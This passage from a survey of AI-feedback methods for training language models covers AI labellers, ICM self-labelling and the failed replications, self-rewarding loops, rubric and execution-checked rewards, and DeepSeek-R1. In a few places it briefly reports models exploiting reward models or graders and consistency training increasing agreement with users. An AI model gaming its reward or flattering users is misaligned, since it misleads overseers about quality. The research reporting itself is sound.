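The GPT-4 labels' much greater consistency didn't make up for this. They deviated from their own majority vote by 0.1 on average, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers' labels. But they could still be biased, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as the AI labeller's probability of preferring an answer differing from people's.

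The experiment also shows why it matters who judges. When people labelled and judged, win rates rose and then fell as training continued, the usual sign of overoptimisation. Win rates didn't fall when GPT-4 did both. If GPT-4 had been the only judge, the researchers would have concluded that much longer training was safe.

### Would the labeller's own answers work as well?

A strong model can also help by writing the demonstrations. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that popular recipes for open models used a weaker model to write demonstrations than to label preferences. Developers fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a public collection of requests with answers from GPT-3.5, and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4. The improvement in the second step might therefore come from introducing a better model, in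 which case fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers could work just as well.

The researchers tested this using the same single-question requests from ShareGPT for both recipes. In the recipe with AI labels, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests. For each remaining request, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and one from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers used these choices as labels for direct preference optimisation. In the other recipe, they fine-tuned the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the requests, without labels.

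The researchers chose conditions that favoured the AI labels. Tests on Llama 7B had shown that fine-tuning on 10% of the requests gave most of the benefit of using them all. Pairs of answers had also worked better when they included one from GPT-3.5 than when the model in training wrote both. GPT-4 judged the results with the same prompt it had used for labelling, so the training labels matched the judge's preferences exactly.

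The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Training on GPT-4's labels improved models that had been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B improved much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the recipe with labels on every base model. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4 for writing answers, labelling and judging.

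When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and labelled the pairs, the labels added little or nothing. This is the most direct evidence for the objection, because the labeller was no stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations.

No people judged these models, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. GPT-4, the judge, may give higher scores to answers in its own style, which would help a model fine-tuned on its answers. But training on GPT-4's preferences should also have raised a model's scores from GPT-4, and that training brought no advantage.

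To find out why Llama 7B gained so little, the researchers swapped its preference data with Mistral 7B's. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with pairs that included its own answers and 47.6% with pairs that included Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The base model evidently mattered far more than whose answers were in the pairs, so Llama's small gain was not simply due to uninformative pairs.

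### Why imitation can beat preference labels

Sharma and colleagues explain the advantage of imitation with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher usually picks answers around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student, the model in training, picks answers around the 40th. One version of the student imitates the teacher. The other learns from labelled pairs of its own answers, which leads to the policy

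π(a) ∝ π_s(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Here π_s(a) is the student's original probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the learned reward, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training favours high rewards. The imitator ended with the higher average reward.

For example, suppose a student gives poor answers (reward 0.2) with probability 0.70, fair answers (0.5) with probability 0.2999 and excellent answers (0.8) with probability 0.0001. After training, the formula gives about 10% poor, 89% fair and 0.6% excellent answers. The student has improved greatly but still almost never gives an excellent answer. Training it to imitate a teacher that usually gives excellent answers would fix that directly. In practice, the student might do even worse than the formula predicts, because its pairs would contain too few excellent answers for a reward model to learn from.

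If the student instead starts with 70% poor, 25% fair and 5% excellent answers, the same formula raises the share of excellent answers to about 78%. So labels should help most when the student can already produce very good answers but rarely does.

This explanation fits the experiment with GPT-3.5's demonstrations, where none of the pairs contained an answer from GPT-4. It fits less well when GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, because the pairs then included GPT-4's excellent answers. The researchers also suggest that the base models of the time may not have been able to improve much beyond what they gained from imitating GPT-4.

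The objection does not apply to human feedback because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, people often prefer detailed answers that they would struggle to write themselves. A model such as GPT-4 can write such answers without difficulty. Comparing two answers may even take more computation than writing one, because the model must read both.

Lee and colleagues at Google started with a model that had learned from human-written summaries. After further training on AI labels, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 79% of the time, compared with 80% after training on human labels. The human demonstrations were evidently weak. The test still compared the labellers fairly, but fine-tuning on summaries written by PaLM 2 L might have worked as well as training on either kind of label.

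### When no stronger teacher is available

Imitation works well when a developer has access to a much stronger model. Dubois and colleagues note that their simulator also relies on one, and that anyone building a state-of-the-art model won't have one. Those developers need to know whether comparisons can make a model's answers better than the ones it was trained on.

Google's direct scoring experiment suggests that AI labels can train as good an assistant as human labels, since people preferred the model that had learned from its own ratings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also supports this. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one from a model with 3 billion parameters and the other from a model with 1.5 billion. The large model improved by learning from the difference between the two answers, even though fine-tuning on the weak answers made it worse.

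A model can therefore learn how to improve from a pair of answers even when neither is worth imitating. But the pairs in that experiment relied on a known difference in model size, so they are stronger evidence for learning from comparisons than for using AI labellers. Together with Sharma and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that a developer should try imitation first if the available teacher is clearly stronger than the model being trained, and that comparisons become more useful as the teacher's advantage shrinks.

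### Later comparisons of labellers

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on 14 preference datasets. Synthetic datasets generally gave better results than human-labelled ones, especially for truthfulness. But most of the datasets also differ in their requests and answers, so the synthetic ones may have done better because stronger models wrote their answers, rather than because an AI labelled them.

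*RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a way to mix human and AI labels, includes a closer comparison. It keeps the dataset the same, changes the labels, and trains with direct preference optimisation:

| Labeller | Win rate on Reddit summaries | Win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | – |

For summaries, this agrees with Lee and colleagues, who used a different labeller and training method. Two experiments now support using AI labels from a capable model on that task. The 3.8-point gap between people and GPT-4o mini suggests that the choice of labeller still matters.

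For dialogue, GPT-4o's labels did clearly worse than human ones, whereas Google had found no difference for helpfulness. Google's researchers chose the best of several prompts for each task and trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which may have made the labeller's job easier. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to know why their results differ. Labellers newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better. On this evidence, though, replacing human labels with AI labels is riskier for general dialogue than for summaries, and developers who do so should have people compare the resulting assistants before relying on the cheaper labels.

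## Can a model label its own outputs without a stronger teacher?

Most of the AI labellers described so far were larger than the model in training or had already learned from human feedback. Lee and colleagues got good results from a labeller of the same size, but their dialogue labeller could already follow instructions. A stricter test of the 2022 conjecture would use a base model as the labeller.

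*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to running that test. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the base model can predict each label from the others, then trains the model on them. This is a form of self-labelling, in which a model labels training data for itself or for a model of the same strength.

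### How the method scores a set of labels

ICM works on claims that are either true or false. A preference label, for instance, becomes the claim that answer A is more helpful and harmless than answer B. The method gives every possible labelling D of the whole dataset a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, the program puts all the other claims and their labels into the base model's prompt and records the log-probability of this claim's label. P is the sum of these log-probabilities. It is high when the labels follow a concept the model has already learned, such as truth, because the model can then infer from the other examples which concept to apply. I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the relative weight of P and I.

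P has a loophole because identical labels can score higher than correct ones. Suppose there are two pairs of answers, and each pair gives two claims to label, that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Suppose also that the correct labels are True, False, True, False, and that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7 when shown the other three. If all four labels are True instead, the model gives each one a higher probability, say 0.9, because language models readily continue a pattern.

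| Labels | P | I | U with α = 1 | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 4 · ln 0.7 = −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | −71.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 4 · ln 0.9 = −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 | −25.1 |

I is 4 because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs in both orders. P alone ranks the useless labelling higher. The penalty reverses this ranking when α is 1 but not when α is 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value. They report that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs contradictions directly. Without any consistency rule, the method nearly always gave every claim in the helpfulness data the same label, though this rarely happened on questions about common misconceptions.

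### The search

The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so the program can't try them all. It starts by giving random labels to eight claims. With no starting labels, the model has too little context to identify the task. If every claim starts with a random label, the search tends to get stuck.

At each step the program picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given all the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries every consistent combination of labels for the two conflicting claims and keeps the one with the highest score. It compares the new total score with the old one only after this step. A correct label can therefore survive even if it contradicts several wrong ones, because the program can fix those first.

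The program always accepts a change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score by d, the program accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. At first, the program has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points. By the thousandth step, T is about 1.3 and the chance of accepting the same change is 2%. Accepting some harmful changes early lets the search leave a poor starting point. When the researchers deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

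### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on the base versions of Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The models judged solutions to school mathematics problems, answers to questions that invite misconceptions, and pairs of answers to ordinary requests. They also decided which of two blog posts a man had written.

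| Task | Prompted base model | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Misconceptions | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except for helpfulness and harmlessness, where each label comes from one crowdworker. On that task the test answers are the majority verdict of four people, so training on ICM's labels matched the majority's preferences slightly better than training on individual people's labels did. Contrast-consistent search, an older unsupervised method that searches the model's internal activations for a direction separating contradictory statements, reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks.

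The prompted base models did little better than guessing on those three tasks, even with a prompt that Anthropic uses to turn base models into assistants. So the models contained the knowledge needed to judge the answers, but an ordinary prompt did not elicit it.

The gender task represents work that people do badly. Five hired annotators were right on only 60% of a test sample, while ICM reached about 80%, almost the same accuracy as training on the true answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out this ability.

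Training on ICM's labels worked better than training on equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues made the second set by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. They suspect ICM's labels worked better because they match the model's own understanding of the task.

The same property limits ICM. The researchers built a dataset of poem pairs in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Nothing the base model has learned about good poems favors mentioning the sun, and it can't infer such an arbitrary preference without labels. Helpfulness is different because the base model was trained on a great deal of human writing in which people help each other well or badly. A developer whose preferences differ from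 the common idea of a good answer would have to state them or label examples.

### An assistant trained on a base model's labels

The first version of the paper used the data behind Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 6,000 comparisons using ICM. An initial reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 comparisons, and the final reward model was trained on all of them. It chose the better answer in 75.0% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons between the two. Both were still far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons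 with the human-supervised assistant.

A later revision switched to a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and 5,000 comparisons. The original search doesn't suit this data because all the labelled examples must fit into one prompt. The new version divides the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one, and has it relabel the part left out. When two labels contradict each other, the program keeps the one the model is more confident in. It repeats this process several times.

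The resulting assistant had about the same average score as its human-supervised counterpart. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In both versions of the experiment, a reward model that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models scored the assistants, and no people compared them. That reward model was probably trained on human labels, so any bias should have favoured the human-supervised assistant, which makes the tie a respectable result. But we can't tell from the experiment which assistant users would prefer.

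The results for the reward models themselves were less favorable to ICM. With 5,000 comparisons, Claude 3.5 Haiku learned slightly better from its own labels than from human ones. Claude 4 Sonnet did better with human labels than with its own, which gave an average of 79% on RewardBench. The gap came largely from two difficult parts of the test, hard chat questions and mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the one built from Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM did better when human labels were scarce, with 5,000 of Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels beating 512 human ones by 6%.

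This is the best available evidence that the 2022 conjecture is at least partly right. The work still involved a good deal of human input. The comparisons came from Anthropic's collection, and people chose the consistency rule and told the model to look for the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" response. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the post announcing the work, says that people still need to write a task description or constitution because ICM gives only limited control over how the model behaves.

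### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Prompting the same base models gave accuracy ranging from slightly above chance to about 75%.

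A second dataset sorts its questions by type of moral reasoning. ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on commonsense cases from 67% to 96%. The dataset's utilitarianism questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, were the hardest for all the models. Mistral-7B improved from 49% to 60% on these, and Llama-3.1-70B from 76% to 82%. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels in most categories.

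Accuracy in these tests means agreement with crowdworkers, and those who labelled the second dataset were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The results therefore show that base models have learned the common moral opinions of such people, which is useful, but they don't show that the models can reason about morality.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They used 8,094 statements that people of some group have some human right, and counted how often a model failed to affirm one. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, tuned models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. However, a program that labels every statement True would make no mistakes on this test. Since mutual predictability favours uniform labels, part of the improvement may come from that tendency rather than from fairer judgement.

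### Failed replications and simpler methods

The ICM results looked so good that Wen and colleagues first suspected an error, but one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. Outsiders have had more difficulty reproducing them. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, ran the published code with settings that the original team had confirmed. On the helpfulness data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached 65% and then declined to 60%. A developer could not stop at the peak, because finding it requires the correct labels. Other researchers told the team about similar problems.

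They also found that the result on misconceptions is not fully unsupervised, because the consistency rule uses the correct labels. Each question in that dataset comes with several candidate answers, and the rule specifies which of them must share a label. For example, one question asks for Europe's biggest city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule requires the four claims to be all true or all false, so if the model is confident about London, the other three get the same label.

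Some of the baselines may also have been too low. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space helped a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had some. On the gender task, the prompted base model scored about 75% in the new tests, which leaves much less room for ICM to improve on it.

Shrivastava and colleagues then tested which parts of ICM are needed. Putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between a bare prompt and a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. Examples evidently help by showing the model what the task is, even if the labels are wrong. A second method, "bootstrapping", labels a batch of examples, removes contradictions, and uses the results as examples for the next batch. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap without optimising mutual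 predictability, although reusing the model's predictions probably raises mutual predictability indirectly. Bootstrapping also needs much less compute. Each step of ICM recomputes the prediction for every example labelled so far, so the work grows with the square of the dataset size. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with Llama-3.1-70B on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

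So the original results may reflect how easy these datasets are more than how well ICM works. The simpler methods fell behind when the team increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 percentage points, while accuracy with the model's own labels mostly stayed flat or fell to 50–55%. The team did not test ICM at this size. They argue that a small training set only brings out knowledge a model already has, whereas a large one teaches it something new, which its own labels can't do. This would also explain why Claude 4 Sonnet benefited more from human labels on the hardest questions.

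### When another concept is easier to find

Without outside labels, a model may settle on a different concept from the one its developers have in mind. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where this could happen. They tested bootstrapping, as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, and several methods that read a model's internal activity.

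In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with a solution chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution had a smaller effect, and changing the tense had almost none. Another dataset contained politicians' statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. Canavan and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly find whatever feature is most prominent to the model, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

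Unsupervised methods can also have trouble with real data. A developer who wants to detect malicious commands will mostly have harmless ones to train on. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, none of the unsupervised methods ranked a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing gives 50%). A classifier trained on human-labelled examples of an unrelated, very easy task reached 87% with the larger Llama model. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the unsupervised methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

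These tests are somewhat artificial, and they leave out ICM and all methods that fine-tune the model. They still matter for training assistants, because agreement with the user is a prominent feature that a model could mistake for quality. This failure would also go unnoticed where self-labelling is most attractive, because nobody there has correct labels to measure its accuracy against.

### Self-rewarding models

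ICM labels answers that already exist. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write answers, grade them and learn from the grades, in repeated rounds. They hoped that as the model improved, it would also become a better grader, so that each round would produce better training data than the last.

In "Self-Rewarding Language Models", researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 top-ranked examples from Open Assistant, selected as Li and colleagues had done for instruction backtranslation. They added 1,630 model-written gradings, keeping only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. The researchers therefore relied on human preferences to select both the answers and the gradings in the seed data.

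In each round, the model writes four answers to a new request. For each answer, it writes a short justification and then gives a grade from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. It grades each answer three times, and the program averages the grades. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their grades are equal, and the model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

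| Model | New training data | Wins and losses against the previous model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 3,200 answers and 1,630 gradings | – | 9.9% |
| After first round | 3,964 pairs | 55.5% and 11.7% | 15.4% |
| After second round | 6,942 pairs | 47.7% and 12.5% | 20.4% |

GPT-4 judged all of these comparisons. The gains are large for so little human data, and the model's grades also came to agree more with human rankings. Despite its name, the process relied on other models. Meta's human-supervised chat model wrote the new requests, and Claude 2 compared versions of the model to decide when to stop each round of training. Yuan and colleagues report that the model in training can write the requests itself.

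Performance in mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The researchers conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. Shrivastava and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about labels.

### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-grading and expected the effect to fade eventually. Others have seen it reverse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) includes a similar procedure as a baseline and reports win rates corrected for answer length. For a Llama-3-8B model, the win rate was 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. For a Mistral-based model, it fell from 15.4% to 14.1% to 14.0% over the same rounds. The paper notes that earlier projects had also shown improvement for three rounds at most. The experiments used the same requests in every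 round, and the paper suggests that new ones might have helped.

A simple calculation shows why a loop of this kind stops improving the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) treats a model's grade for an answer as the log-probability it gives that answer. With this reward and β set to 1, the formula from the section on human and AI labels squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. One round changes them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a second to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The rounds add no new information and only make the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. This improves the model if that answer is the best one, although it can't improve much further, but reinforces a mistake if the answer is wrong.

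A real grader does more than this, because it reads the answer and may give a high grade to one it would rarely write. But its grades also become less useful as the answers improve, because more answers probably receive similar grades near the top of the scale, and the difference between the best and worst of four shrinks.

Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up to Yuan and colleagues' work, is meant to keep the grader improving. The model writes answers, grades them, and then judges which of its own gradings are better. It trains on both the comparisons between answers and the comparisons between gradings. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the reason for this step: if the grader doesn't improve, the quality of its feedback stops rising and the model learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. However, the judgements about gradings come from the same model, so this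 step adds no outside information.

Meta-Rewarding also corrects for length, because graders tend to prefer long answers and repeated training magnifies that preference. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a severe case, using a separate reward model rather than self-grading. After three rounds of training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Its raw win rate had risen quickly, but its win rate corrected for length was far lower. A length penalty largely prevented this growth in length.

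In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model judges the individual steps of its solutions to math problems rather than the whole answer. Its judgements remained good over rounds of training without further grading examples, and it learned to solve problems in fewer but longer steps.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Self-grading can only help if a model can recognise answers better than those it normally writes. This seems plausible for prose. Askell and colleagues' base models, for instance, could pick the more honest of two answers but made things up in conversation. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether checking is easier than answering depends on the task. Checking a program by running it on test cases is usually easier than writing it, but checking a multiplication takes about as much work as doing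 it.

When judging a solution is no easier than producing one, training a model on its own verdicts may make it less accurate. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) had a small model rank its own solutions to school mathematics problems. The model's scores were slightly negatively correlated with a stronger judge's (−0.2). Direct preference optimisation, which used only the best and worst solutions, raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the model's own scores and 7.7 points with the stronger judge's. A method that learned from the whole ranking lowered accuracy from about 68% to 55% with the model's own scores. Direct preference optimisation raised accuracy by 3.3 points when it used a simple measure of the model's confidence instead of its explicit judgement.

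Chen and colleagues train a model without asking it to judge its own answers. Given only a topic, a tuned model with 3 billion parameters makes up problems and tries each one several times. For arithmetic and algebra, an attempt earns a reward if its answer matches the most common one. For programming, the model also writes five test cases, and the reward is the share of them that a program passes.

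| Task | Before training | Rewarded for format only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Programming problems | 32.0% | – | 39.1% |

These are real gains on tasks where Yuan and colleagues' method had failed, though for linear equations most of the improvement came from learning the required format. Majority voting works when correct attempts agree and wrong attempts are spread across different answers. If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a majority vote over nine independent attempts is right at least 73% of the time. If it is right in 40% of attempts but makes the same mistake in the other 60%, the mistake will usually win the vote and be rewarded.

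Agreement also doesn't measure tact or helpfulness, since two good answers may have little in common. And a model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer to everything, a loophole that appeared in ICM's score. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, want developers to train for consistency much more widely, but for this reason they recommend combining it with correct answers or outside rewards. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user. Test cases partly avoid the problem, because the result of running a test doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But in Chen and colleagues' method the model also writes the tests, so a program can pass all five and still be wrong.

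## Can written criteria and automatic checks replace preference labels?

Preference labels don't record why one answer is better than another. A developer can instead write a list of what a good answer must do and check each answer against it. Anyone can read this standard, and changing it means editing a line instead of relabelling thousands of pairs. Constitutional AI's principles were already written criteria, but most were so general that the model labelling the answers had to decide what counted as harmful. Newer methods use narrower yes-or-no questions that a program or a model can answer.

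### One request, three kinds of check

Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary, in French, of an article about a flood, and wants it to name two causes. A program can check the length. Someone first has to decide how much leeway "100-word" allows, for example:

pass if 90 ≤ number of words ≤ 110

A language-detection program can check that the text is in French. Neither program can check whether the summary names two causes, so a grading model reads the article and the summary and answers yes or no. A grading model and a program can also check a single criterion together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grading model picks out the relevant value from an answer and passes it to a scoring tool. If there is no suitable tool, the grading model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 itself.

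Reinforcement learning needs a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. If French and the two causes are essential and length is important, four possible summaries score as follows:

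| Summary | Length | French | Two causes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 words, French, two causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 130 words, French, two causes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 98 words, French, one cause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 98 words, English, two causes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

The weights affect the scores. If length were also essential, the last three summaries would tie at 0.67. A weighted list of criteria like this is called a rubric.

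### Instructions with their own test code

In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) from Alibaba's Qwen team automated the first kind of check. In their method, AutoIF, a language model writes both the instructions and the code that tests whether an answer follows them. The researchers started with a small set of handwritten instructions, each with one constraint, such as answering only in words that begin with B. A model wrote variations on these, then wrote several checking programs and several test cases for each variation. The test cases are sample answers marked as passing or failing.

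Since the model can make mistakes in any of these, AutoIF checks them against each other. It keeps a program only if it runs and gives the right result on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the programs get it right. The model then translates each program back into an instruction without seeing the original instruction. A separate model compares the two instructions, and AutoIF discards the roughly 15% of cases where they contradict each other.

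Next, AutoIF attaches each remaining instruction to 16 real user requests, and the model writes eight answers to each combination. An answer must pass more than half of the programs. Because some combinations make no sense, such as a news article of two words, the model also rates from 1 to 10 how well the answer, the request and the instruction fit together. AutoIF drops anything below 8. With Qwen2-72B as the model, this filtering reduced about 123,000 candidates to 10,000 training examples. AutoIF also forms preference pairs from answers that pass and answers that fail, using the programs' results as the preference labels.

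Dong and colleagues used two tests: IFEval, which has about 500 requests with instructions that a program can check, and FollowBench, which includes open-ended instructions that GPT-4 grades. The table shows results after training on the model's own fresh answers. The IFEval results use lenient scoring.

| Model trained | Model that wrote the data | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | The same model | 80.4% → 82.3% | 62.9% → 67.5% |
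| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | The same model | 83.8% → 85.6% | 60.9% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 43.6% → 46.6% | 52.3% → 56.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | 43.6% → 59.5% | 52.3% → 55.7% |

The two large models improved after training on data they had written themselves, and they improved more on FollowBench than on IFEval. Practice with checkable instructions therefore seems to help with other instructions too. But both models had already been tuned, so AutoIF was refining existing assistants rather than creating new ones. GPT-4's data helped the small model far more on IFEval than Qwen's did, but slightly less on FollowBench, which suggests that skill with checkable constraints only partly carries over to other instructions. Without the filters, Qwen2-7B lost 2.2 of the 3.0 points it had gained on IFEval.

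### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers alone

AutoIF checks the form of an answer. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether the answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much such checks could improve a base model without demonstrations or preference labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, R1-Zero.

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part compared the model's final answer with the known correct one or ran its code on test cases. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between markers, before the answer. DeepSeek used no reward model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

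For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If only the accuracy part of the reward is counted and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

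During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning became much longer, and it began to check and reconsider its steps, though nobody had shown it how. This is strong evidence that a large base model can learn to reason without human feedback on its answers, although R1-Zero still needed questions with known solutions. DeepSeek also notes that the web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from assistants that people had trained.

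However, R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Training didn't discourage this, because a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

### What R1 needed in addition

To turn this approach into a usable assistant, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The extra reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then did another round of supervised fine-tuning, which included writing and other general tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined checkable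 rewards with two reward models.

The developers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an already tuned model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure the preferred answers were not longer overall. They trained the safety model on 106,000 requests with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

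| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| IFEval (strict) | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model to compare answers to general requests. The last stage raised these two scores a great deal but barely changed mathematics scores, so AI preference labels probably produced much of the improvement that checkable rewards could not. The size of the gain is less certain because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's own format, so the training may have taught R1 to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

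DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to overoptimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* lists writing as a task where it is hard to build a reliable reward.

### Rules for when and how to refuse

OpenAI has used model-graded criteria more narrowly, to train an assistant to follow a detailed policy on refusals (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). Human labellers had not always applied such policies as intended. For instance, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some labellers favoured replies with an American hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

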